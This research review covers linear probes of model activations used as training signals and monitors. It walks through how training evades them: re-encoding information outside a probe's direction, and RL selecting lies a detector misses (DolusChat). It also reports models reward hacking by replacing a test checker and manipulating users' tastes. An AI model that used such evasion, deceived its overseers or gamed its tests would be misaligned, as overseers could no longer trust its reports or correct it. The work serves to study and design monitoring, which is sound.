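A preference probe must track changes in a user's tastes and respond to little else. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested similar probes, for demographic traits, on three open models with 14,000 templated conversations. Simulated users sometimes introduced themselves with a demographic trait, then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. The probes identified the traits perfectly from the introductions. After six rounds on neutral topics, accuracy was still above 90 per cent in Llama, but for age it had fallen to 67 per cent in OLMo.

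When users brought up topics stereotypically associated with another group, the models sometimes stopped representing them as they had described themselves. All three models did this for gender. A user who had said he was a man could come to be represented as a woman after asking about clothing design. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe's weights to push the representation back toward the stated identity. The problem is worse for a recommender, because it helps choose the topics. Showing someone many cycling posts could change the probe's reading of their interest in cycling even if they hadn't become more interested.

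The representation can also change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of age probes on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, used 96 conversations in which a different person took over partway through. The probe's reading switched immediately when the new person announced the change, and otherwise took up to two turns on average. The model's own reports were a poor substitute for the probe, because the model overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked for the user's age group.

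Another small project, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), tested whether such information persists through a conversation. It covered 121 facts that people often get wrong, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. A simulated user implied that they believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure, then talked about something else for three to six turns. A probe at the end of the conversation identified the user's belief 81.7 per cent of the time on facts it had not seen in training, compared with 57.9 per cent for a classifier that used only the text of the conversation.

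When the experimenter stopped the final token from attending to the user's first message, the probe's accuracy fell to between 38 and 40 per cent, not far above chance for three options. Retraining the probe under the same restriction didn't help. The model had apparently retrieved the belief from the earlier text as required, rather than carrying it forward in a form that a linear probe could read. Overwriting what the probe reads at one token would therefore leave the original message available to later tokens.

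The directions for different facts also had little in common. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.15, and pushing the model along their average did not reliably steer it. These results come from one person's project on one small model, but if tastes work the same way, a direction found with cycling videos may reveal little about someone's taste in politics.

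A direction may persist while its meaning changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers, the false answers looked true along that direction. Including opposite-day examples when fitting the direction made it more robust, but it still reversed during conversations about the model's consciousness or spiritual powers. The reversal affected questions related to the conversation, while readings on general facts stayed roughly the same.

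Lampinen and colleagues did not study users, but their result makes it risky to fit a preference probe once and assume that the same score means the same thing months later. Checking the probe on unrelated examples may give false reassurance, because those were the examples on which readings stayed reliable in their study.

### What exists for tastes and opinions

Work on preferences themselves is more scattered. A recommender represents each user as a list of numbers, which is a natural place to look for preferences. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) trained a language model to turn such lists into written profiles of what people like. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) found that a single direction in a model's text representations agreed 73.7 per cent of the time with human judgments of which situations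 were more pleasant. That direction concerns what people in general find pleasant, so it cannot tell one user from another.

A few of the attributes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* come closer to individual preferences and opinions: political orientation, trust in AI, whether the user wants the truth or confirmation, and whether they prefer anecdotes or data as evidence. But a probe labelled "trust in AI" might measure little more than whether the user seems friendly. The directions from sceptical to trusting, from hostile to conversational, from adversarial to benign, and from low to high tolerance of AI errors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

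For recommendations, the most relevant evidence is from Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote matched conversations with and without demographic hints, such as a mention of a food or a festival, and asked five open models to recommend five films. For each pair of conversations, they compared the plots of the recommended films and measured how far the hints had shifted the model's activations. The correlation between the two measures was 0.87 in the strongest case, but weak where the hints had not changed the recommendations.

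The researchers also removed the hint's direction from the activations while the model was answering. This could suppress the change in recommendations, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics. When a conversation hinted at two traits, however, they could remove the influence of one and leave the other intact only for some models and traits. The direction still represents a demographic trait, and the films a model associates with a group are a crude guide to what any member of it enjoys. The study supports the idea that a readable internal quantity can affect recommendations, but it doesn't show that this quantity captures everything the model has inferred about the user's taste.

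### Two gaps

A preference probe's reading can therefore differ from what the user wants for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The probe may capture only part of what the model represents about the user's preference, or the model's representation may itself be wrong. A better probe can reduce only the first kind of error, because even a probe that read the model perfectly would reproduce the model's mistakes about the user.

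Suppose a recommender predicts that a user will love cycling videos after a month of seeing them, but the user will actually be bored. If the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, it has an incentive to cultivate a taste that will never develop. A probe that measures the model's prediction can reveal this incentive, but one that somehow measured the user's true future taste would not, because that taste won't change.

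Now suppose the posts will also make the user angrier about motorists, and the model doesn't predict this. If the reward comes from the model's predictions, the change adds no reward and can happen only as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues required stability to rule out such side effects. If the reward comes from real clicks, it rises when the angrier user clicks more. Reinforcement learning can then favour the posts that cause the anger, even though the learned world model doesn't represent the effect and so even a complete probe of that model would miss it.

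The first gap is a problem even if the model predicts its users perfectly. The second matters most when real users supply the reward, or when influence does harm without increasing the reward.

### A preference in two parts

Suppose the preference variable Z has a part Z₁ that the probe has located and a part Z₂ that it hasn't. Z₂ might sit in another layer, or in a direction that matters only for certain topics. The recommender's action *a* affects both parts, and both affect the return:

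U(a, Z₁(a), Z₂(a))

The designer wants to hold the whole preference at its default course, which would give U(*a*, Z₁(*ā*), Z₂(*ā*)). But an edit can only reach what the probe has located, so the agent is actually trained on

U(a, Z₁(ā), Z₂(a))

The edit cuts the path from the action through Z₁ to the return. The path through Z₂ remains, so by the graphical test the diagram still admits an incentive to control Z₂. If the designer drew the preference as one node, the diagram would wrongly show that the incentive was gone.

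This does not require the model to hide anything, because the probe never captured Z₂. The argument would hold even if the learned world model were frozen and only the part that chooses posts were trained, since freezing the representation preserves both what the probe captures and what it misses. Information can also move out of the probed direction during training, which is an additional problem.

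If the model computes Z₂ from Z₁ after the edited layer, replacing Z₁ with its default also changes the input to Z₂ and may remove some of the remaining influence. But the edit doesn't affect Z₂ if the model has already computed it by that layer. An accurate probe reading at one layer therefore does not establish that an edit there will remove all of the preference's influence.

### When influence moves and when it is left over

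The graph shows that an incentive can remain, but not how much influence will remain or whether the agent will put more effort into the part the probe misses. Both depend on how the two routes compete, as a small invented example shows.

An agent can put effort x₁ ≥ 0 into moving the user through Z₁ and effort x₂ ≥ 0 into moving them through Z₂. Each unit of effort moves the user by one unit on either route. The agent earns 1 per unit through Z₁ and 0.8 per unit through Z₂, for a total of x₁ + 0.8x₂. The probe measures only x₁.

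First, suppose the cost depends only on total effort and equals (x₁ + x₂)²/2. Any effort spent on the second route would then earn more on the first, so the agent sets x₂ = 0 and maximises x₁ − x₁²/2, which gives x₁ = 1.

Now the designer removes all credit for x₁, so the agent maximises 0.8x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)²/2. Effort on the first route now only lowers this value, so x₁ falls to zero, and the best value of x₂ is 0.8. Total influence has fallen by only 20 per cent, although the drop in the probe's reading from 1 to 0 looks like complete success. All the remaining influence comes through the second route, which the agent was not using before.

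If the two routes instead have separate costs, x₁²/2 + x₂²/2, the agent can choose each effort independently. It starts at (1, 0.8) and moves to (0, 0.8) when it no longer gets credit for x₁. The reading falls from 1 to 0, as before, but total influence falls from 1.8 to 0.8, or about 56 per cent. The remaining 0.8 was there from the start, so no influence moved to the second route.

Intermediate cases fit the same formula if the cost is x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + *c*x₁x₂, where *c* measures the degree to which effort on one route raises the cost of effort on the other. It is 1 for the shared budget and 0 for separate costs. If *c* is negative, effort on one route lowers the cost of effort on the other.

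| Relation between the routes | *c* | Choice before (x₁, x₂) | Choice after (x₁, x₂) | Total influence | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 1 → 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0, 0.8) | 1.2 → 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Separate | 0 | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 1.8 → 0.8 | 0 |
| Each helps the other | −0.5 | (1.87, 1.73) | (0.53, 1.07) | 3.6 → 1.6 | −0.67 |

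Displacement thus depends on whether the routes are substitutes. In the first three rows, the agent ends in the same state, but the amount of unseen influence that existed beforehand differs. An auditor who looked only at the trained system could not tell these cases apart. To find out whether the intervention pushed influence into Z₂, the auditor would have to measure that influence both before and after the intervention.

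In the last row, the intervention also reduces unseen influence, because the agent has less reason to make the effort that supported it. The reading stays above zero even though the agent no longer gets any credit for x₁, because the agent still puts some effort into the first route to make the second easier. A positive reading after training therefore doesn't prove that the credit was removed incorrectly.

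A recommender with one slot to fill probably resembles the shared-budget case, since a post that works through Z₁ takes the place of one that works through Z₂. A chatbot may have more freedom, because it can choose both its arguments and its tone in the same reply. The reward can also make routes substitutes for each other. If either a stronger taste or a stronger habit is enough to bring a user back tomorrow, an agent that already relies on one gains little from adding the other until the designer stops rewarding the first.

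## How training can move preference information away from the probe

A probe may miss some of a model's information about a user's preferences even before the model is trained against it, and training can increase the amount it misses. If a high probe reading lowers the training score but the model still needs that information, its weights can shift until the information is encoded in activations the probe doesn't read. This re-encoding requires no plan or intent, and it can happen in a model with only two adjustable parameters.

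### Re-encoding with two numbers

Suppose a model has to pass a preference signal of strength 1 to the layers that predict clicks. It carries part of the signal, *a*, along the direction the probe reads and the rest, *b*, along a direction the probe doesn't read. The later layers add the two together. The loss is

(1 − a − b)² + λa²

The first term is the prediction error, which is zero when the whole signal is transmitted. The second term penalises the probe's reading. Before the penalty is applied, the model is at (*a*, *b*) = (1, 0), so the probe detects the whole signal.

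Let *r* = 1 − *a* − *b* be the missing part of the signal. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent adds 0.2(*r* − *a*) to *a* and 0.2*r* to *b*. At the start nothing is missing, so the first step only lowers *a*, from 1 to 0.8. A fifth of the signal is now missing, so the prediction error affects the second step along with the penalty, and the model moves to *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0.04.

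| Step | Reading *a* | Unread part *b* | Signal reaching the predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For three steps the reading and the signal both fall, as they would if training were removing the information. After that the signal recovers while the reading keeps falling. Training ends at (0, 1), where the reading is zero but the predictions are as good as they were at the start, so a refit probe would detect the whole signal.

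If *b* cannot change, the best value of *a* is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 1. Half the signal is then lost, so lowering the reading makes predictions less accurate. If *b* is free to change, training ends at (0, 1) for any positive λ. With small steps, a stronger penalty only makes training reach that point sooner. Real networks probably fall between these cases, because later layers have to learn to use the new direction. Adding a small term, 0.1*b*², to the loss, for example, moves the end point to about (0.08, 0.83).

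The preference information moves only because the task requires it. Otherwise, the penalty would push *a* to zero and nothing would push *b* up. A chatbot can write polite replies without making much use of information about toxicity, but a recommender can hardly predict clicks without representing users' tastes. The pressure to re-encode should therefore be stronger for preferences than for toxicity, the property studied in one of the main experiments.

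### Overwriting the reading

The path-specific objective replaces the reading with a default value instead of penalising it. This too can lead to re-encoding if the model of the user keeps learning to predict clicks from the edited activations. In the two-number model, *a* then no longer affects the predictions, so the loss becomes (1 − *b*)² and *a* stays at 1. *b* rises to 0.2 after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten.

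The probe still reads the preference correctly while a second copy of the preference forms elsewhere in the activations. Neither checking the probe's accuracy on the full activations nor refitting it on them would reveal the second copy. An auditor would have to look for the preference in the activations after the edit.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a two-layer linear network. When a fixed edit deletes one direction from the activations, the weights along that direction get no gradient and don't change. A new encoding of the deleted feature immediately starts to grow along the direction that the next layer already uses for the rest of the task. Its growth rate depends on how strongly the remaining error correlates with the feature. In networks that carry each layer's input forward unchanged,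 as most language models do, training gives every layer below the edit the same push to rebuild the feature.

A designer can avoid this by training the user model on unedited activations and freezing it before the recommender starts to learn, but any preference information the probe already missed will remain.

### Attributes that survived removal

Fairness researchers encountered a related problem several years earlier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it had mentioned another user. They wanted the networks' internal encodings of tweets to carry no information about the author's race, gender or age. During training, a second network, called the adversary, learned to guess the attribute from the encoding. The encoder received the adversary's gradient with the sign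 reversed, so it learned to make the adversary fail. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing was right half the time.

The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent and stayed there, which looked like success. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the final encodings of the same tweets.

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
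|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. In the sentiment task, a new classifier correctly identified race 59.7 per cent of the time on tweets not used in training, up from 56.0 per cent. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the original 56.0 per cent to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

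The adversary kept learning throughout, so it was harder to evade than a fixed probe. The experiment cannot establish that information moved, because some of it may always have been in a form the adversary failed to detect. But it is good evidence that one classifier can score at chance while another, built the same way, still detects the information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the 2018 test could not show whether a network used the attribute. They measured use by testing classifiers on cases where the usual correlation between the attribute and the right answer does not hold. On two Twitter tasks modelled on the 2018 ones, adversarial training hardly reduced reliance on the attribute. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, it made a classifier that had not used the attribute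 start using it.

Kumar and colleagues trace the failure to the probe. If an attribute correlates with the main task, a probe for the attribute tends to put some weight on the task's features. They prove that this can happen even when the attribute's own features separate the two groups perfectly, because the task's features can widen the gap between the hardest cases.

Deleting such a probe's direction mixes the two kinds of feature. Let *m* be a network's evidence about someone's profession and *g* its evidence about their gender, and suppose the gender probe has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting that direction turns *m* into 0.64*m* − 0.48*g*, so a classifier that used only profession now depends on gender as well.

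One standard method repeated this step many times, with a new probe each time. Kumar and colleagues ran it on classifiers that did not use the attribute, so it should have left them unchanged. Whenever the attribute correlated with the task, accuracy fell to chance on the contradiction dataset and below 60 per cent on the Twitter tasks. Stopping early could make a classifier rely more on the attribute. In a synthetic dataset, changing the attribute shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points after partial removal, more than it had before any removal.

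A preference probe seems especially likely to have this problem, because a taste for cycling correlates strongly with clicks on cycling posts. The probe's direction may include some of what makes a post relevant. If so, penalizing the probe's reading would discourage relevant posts as well as influence on users.

### What cleaner erasure leaves behind

Later methods were better at removing information that a linear probe can read. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, shifts the activations so that their average is the same for every value of the attribute. This prevents a linear probe from recovering the attribute, without the long series of deletions.

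But Fel and colleagues found that information could survive LEACE in a nonlinear form. They trained an image model, DINOv2, to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and applied LEACE at a middle layer during training to try to make the model ignore the background. At that layer, a refit linear probe had an AUC of 0.59 for the background, not far above chance, but a nonlinear probe had an AUC above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

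A network can keep preference information even when the average activation is the same for every preference, by storing the information as a product. Suppose a preference *p* and an unrelated feature *c* are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and one activation carries *pc*. The average of *pc* is zero for either value of *p*, so a linear probe cannot recover *p* from it. A later layer that also receives *c* can multiply the two to get *p*, because *c*² = 1. Fel and colleagues found that a toy network came to rely mainly on a code of roughly this kind when they erased the linear signal again at least every ten steps. This result is one reason for the dispute over refitting probes during training.

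In Fel and colleagues' experiments on the image model, training sometimes moved the information about the background and sometimes removed it, depending on the penalty and the layer. When the penalty targeted a fixed background direction, the model encoded the background along another direction, much as in the two-number model. With some last-layer penalties that were re-aimed at the background every 100 steps, even a nonlinear probe could no longer read the background. However, a bird classifier can work without information about the background, while a recommender that lost all information about tastes would be much less useful.

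### Sycophancy and toxicity

Papadatos and Freedman did not train any model weights in their sycophancy experiment, so the experiment could not have caused re-encoding. Their probe, built from 398 examples, was 94 per cent accurate in testing. It also separated sycophantic from other answers on a political quiz it had not been trained on.

They did run into the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. A probe trained only on opinion questions classified any agreement with the user as sycophancy, so they added factual questions, on which agreeing with a user who was right did not count as sycophantic. When they used a second reward model, which already discouraged sycophancy, the penalty reduced it further.

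Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a model with no prior safety training. They fitted each toxicity probe to activations from 500 of the model's replies, which a separate text classifier had labeled. They held two probes out of the training and fitted two new ones at the end. They measured toxicity as the share of toxic replies to 100 new prompts. The results come from a single seed.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refit probes |
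|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, ranked by text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference training, ranked by one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training, ranked by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Predicting toxic comments, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Predicting toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
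| Predicting toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before preference training, the toxicity rate was 0.23. Ranking replies by probe readings cut it to 0.14 or 0.15, a slightly smaller reduction than the text classifier achieved, and every kind of probe still worked well afterwards. Probe accuracy fell most after training that used the text classifier and no probe, so a drop in a probe's AUC is not enough to show that a model has adapted to the probe.

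Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. Since the probe only chooses the pairs, any such effect would have to come from the labels. This is plausible because a probe's labels follow a distinction that the model already represents in a simple form, while a text classifier's labels may not. The model trained on the text classifier also wrote the fewest toxic replies, which may also explain the result, since it could have left fewer toxic examples for fitting and testing the new probes.

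Penalizing the probe's reading in the training loss gave a result that looks more like re-encoding. With one probe, the training probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. Refit probes reached 0.973. But the drop is small, and Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy.

The penalty also did little to reduce toxic behaviour. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without a penalty and to 35% with one. A separate comparison used the average reading of ten probes and values of λ from 1 to 1,000. Between 36% and 42% of replies were toxic after that training, compared with 40% without a penalty. Re-encoding would produce this pattern, but so would a penalty that never compares the model's own possible replies.

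Wehner and Fritz fitted the ten probes in the same way to samples from the same data, but the probes point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Apparently, many directions could be used to detect toxicity before any training against a probe. In the two-number model, this means *b* may not have started at zero. A model that can already use another direction has less to learn when training penalizes one.

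Toxicity is also easier to recognise in text than a reply's effect on someone's tastes. Even for toxicity, Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether preference training had changed the model's internal processing or only its replies. They also cite several studies in which models learned to evade monitors that read their activations.

### Larger losses when gradients pass through the probe

Fel and colleagues found much larger drops in two experiments with reinforcement learning. In the first, a nine-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by opening a file it had been told not to read. They subtracted a probe's score for this cheating from the reward. In one version they also let the gradient pass through the score, which adds a term that changes activations directly.

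The original probe was tested on a fixed set of texts from before training, so any loss of accuracy had to come from changed activations. When the gradient passed through the probe, its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates, close to chance. In the other versions, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Refit probes scored 0.97 or 0.98 in every case, so the activations still encoded the preference information linearly.

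Cheating nearly disappeared whether or not the gradient passed through the probe. Re-encoding broke the original probe but did not bring the cheating back, probably because the score also lowered the reward for responses that cheated. It did harm monitoring, because anyone who relied on the old probe afterwards would have missed much of any later cheating.

The second experiment penalised harmful answers in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while refit probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on one model, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones.

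To isolate the cause, Fel and colleagues took a version of the training in which a frozen copy of the model scored harmfulness, and added a penalty from a fixed probe on the trained model's own activations. The penalty alone lowered the original probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. Each setting had only one seed, but the drop appeared in both models. This is the most direct evidence here that training against a probe can move the information it reads.

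A model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, just as a recommender must represent users' tastes to serve them. A designer who puts a probe's preference reading directly in the loss should therefore expect the model to re-encode preferences in a form the probe misses. The evidence is more encouraging for using the reading in the reward, where the original probes lost some accuracy but stayed useful.

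### What ordinary training does to a probe

Some of these changes might have happened even without a probe in training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, fitted a linear probe before reinforcement learning and used it only to examine the results. Their model had to decide whether a statement could be derived from given facts and rules. It received some reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and in some runs it came to give that answer on most of the puzzles where it was wrong.

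In ten models that had collapsed in this way, the old probe still separated derivable from underivable puzzles, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its readings had shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable puzzles as derivable. In runs that ended with an honest model, the same probe and cutoff were right at least 91 per cent of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite Shi and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning made a model worse at admitting that it didn't know an answer, while probes fitted beforehand could still distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

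The direction that best separates two classes can change even more. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a model of 0.6 billion parameters with a publicly released version trained further with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Probes fitted separately to each version distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly (AUC 1.00), but the cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions averaged only about 0.45, an angle of roughly 63 degrees.

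The perfect scores mean little, since a classifier that used only the words in the 400 prompts had an AUC of 0.99. The angle between the probes is also weak evidence by itself, because Wehner and Fritz's ten probes differed by larger angles within a single unchanged model. However, Nabi also measured the difference between the two groups' average activations on the same prompts before and after training. The direction of this difference rotated by about as much as the probe did, which differences between samples cannot explain.

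A probe can still work after the direction of a signal rotates. If a signal changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2) in the two-number model, its direction turns by 50 degrees, but the part that the probe reads is still 1. Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with a harmfulness score from a frozen copy. The harmfulness direction in one model rotated by about 50 degrees, while the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A rotated direction or a small fall in accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that pressure from the probe caused re-encoding. To check for that, a developer would need to compare the model with one that had the same training without the probe.

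A shift in a probe's readings could matter more for preferences than for lying or toxicity, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, while the path-specific objective uses the readings' actual values. Suppose a probe reads 2 for users who like cycling and 0 for those who don't, and after training it reads 5 and 3. Its AUC is unchanged. But a default of 1, recorded before training, now represents less interest in cycling than any user has. Replacing the readings with that default would distort the predicted clicks for everyone, including users whose tastes the recommender never influenced.

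## How an agent can keep its influence by changing its behaviour

Training can lower a probe's reading even if the model still represents its users' preferences exactly as before. It only has to make the model favour replies that still influence the user but happen to give a low reading. Unlike re-encoding, this doesn't change what the reading means. The model instead produces more of the replies that the probe got wrong from the start.

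### How selection finds the probe's mistakes

If two replies influence a user equally but the probe detects the influence in only one, the undetected reply scores higher, so reinforcement learning makes replies like it more common. The model doesn't need to know about the probe or intend to evade it, just as the recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulation didn't plan to make their users predictable.

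Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of reply. Plain replies don't change the user's preferences and score 1. Obvious pushes change those preferences, but the probe detects them and the penalty lowers their score to −1. Hidden pushes change the preferences just as much, but the probe misses them, so they score 2. Before training, 50 per cent of replies are plain, 49 per cent are obvious pushes and 1 per cent are hidden pushes.

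If training also includes a KL penalty with weight β, the policy that maximises the average score minus that penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(*y*) is the reply's starting probability and R(*y*) its score. A small β makes differences in score count for more.

| KL weight β | Plain | Obvious push | Hidden push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
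| 1 | 84.2% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| 0.25 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

Obvious pushes become rarer in every row, so the probe's readings improve too. With β at 0.5, the penalty mostly works, and pushes of both kinds fall from 50 per cent of replies to about 14 per cent. But with β at 0.1, nearly every reply is a push, and the probe detects almost none of them.

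A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero in this formula, and in practice training can reinforce only what the model writes. A run that samples 256 replies at each of 400 steps produces about 102,000 replies. A kind of reply that the model writes once in a hundred times will appear in 92 per cent of those steps, but one that it writes once in a million times has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the whole run. Training can still reach rare replies gradually if replies partway toward them score a little better than the rest.

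### Training with a lie detector

The scores in the example above come from Cundy and Gleave, who studied this process with lies and simulated raters. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains facts given to an AI assistant, a related question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the given facts.

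The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5 per cent of the examples and varied its cutoff to change its true positive rate, the share of lies it flags. They then used the simulated raters' labels to train models with either DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several new answers to each question and training compares them.

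With GRPO, the result depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. When that rate was below about 70 per cent, the trained models lied on more than 85 per cent of questions, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. The share of final answers that were lies was 93 per cent in a run with a true positive rate of 57 per cent, and 8 per cent in a run with a rate of 95 per cent. DPO kept deception under 25 per cent at realistic true positive rates, and a DPO run with a rate of 82 per cent ended with 15 per cent lies.

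The raters' average judgment cannot explain the 93 per cent figure. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie about 12 per cent of the time (the paper states 5 per cent, but its formula gives 12). If the detector flags 57 per cent of lies, the lie wins about 38 per cent of comparisons overall, so a model that gave whichever kind of answer won more often would have become honest. GRPO instead favoured the kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss, which the raters usually preferred to the truth. A true positive rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector will do on the lies that training selects.

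The trained models could lower the detector's score only by writing different text, not by re-encoding, because the detector always read the original model's activations. Many of their lies still scored well above the truthful answers but below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have caught more lies but also caused more false alarms.

### Why each condition mattered

A high true positive rate seems to have worked by keeping the reward model from learning that raters liked undetected lies. When the detector caught over 90 per cent of lies, the labelled data contained few undetected ones to learn from. This protection depends partly on what the reward model fails to learn. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, trained on the true scores, GRPO generally produced more deception at the same true positive rate.

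The size of the KL penalty mattered much more when the detector's true positive rate was about 70 per cent than when it was about 91 per cent. At the lower rate, models trained with a very small penalty gave undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time, and a larger penalty brought deception down toward zero. The larger penalty helped because it kept models close to the starting model, which was fairly honest. The smallest penalties also made the answers degenerate, until at one setting they all followed the same template.

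DPO never tries new answers, so it gets no feedback on which variations fool the detector. Cundy and Gleave point out that a model which lied exactly as often as the raters preferred lies would become steadily more deceptive as the detector got worse. The DPO models stayed much closer to that pattern than the GRPO models did, which suggests they learned the raters' general tolerance for lies without learning to tailor answers to the detector. But reinforcement learning also finds better answers by trying new ones, and DPO usually gives somewhat weaker results on ordinary tasks.

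These experiments used one dataset and a fixed rule for the raters. They also had no measure of answer quality apart from honesty, so a model could stop lying without doing worse at anything else.

### Larger models

It was unclear how model size would affect these results, because lies are easier to detect in the activations of larger models, but larger reward models are also better at learning what raters fail to notice. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The same KL weight lets some models change more than others, so the researchers adjusted it during training to keep every model at about the same distance from its starting behaviour.

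With a true positive rate of 99 per cent, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest. For Llama, the improvement with size was robust only at true positive rates of 80 per cent or more. For Qwen, it was clear at 90 and 99 per cent but not at 70 per cent or below.

At the lower true positive rates, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies. But larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, which appears to have offset this preference. In most comparisons, a statistical analysis gave the two factors about equal weight. Hollinsworth and colleagues also refitted the detector on the trained models' own activations, and the rate of undetected lies changed no more than it normally varies between runs. The remaining lies were due to the models' behaviour, with no sign that training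 had changed how the models represented lying internally.

The detector wrongly flagged far more truthful answers when it was trained on data other than DolusChat. With the cutoff set to catch 90 per cent of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9 per cent for Qwen. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, detectors trained on other datasets of true and false statements flagged between 3.7 and 14 per cent for Llama, and a detector trained on one of those datasets flagged between 43 and 67 per cent for Qwen. A developer can catch more lies by lowering the cutoff, but with a poorly matched detector they would soon have to reject or recheck a large share of the honest answers.

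### Cheating on programming tests

In the lie-detector work, the probe only labelled data. Wong, Engels and Nanda put a probe directly in the reward in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Their model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for solving a programming problem and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could also get the 3 points by replacing the function that checked its answer. Without any safeguard, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs.

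Subtracting 3 points whenever a probe flagged a response did little to prevent cheating, which still occurred in most runs. To find out how, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the same responses twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. At first the probe missed cheating even with the original model's activations, so the responses themselves had changed. The trained model's activations began to give lower readings than the original's for the same text only after cheating had become common.

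The agent therefore changed its behaviour first, and its activations shifted later, although no gradient passed through the probe. Wong and colleagues treat the shift as learned evasion, but part of it may be a by-product of training on so many cheating responses, since ordinary training can also change a probe's readings.

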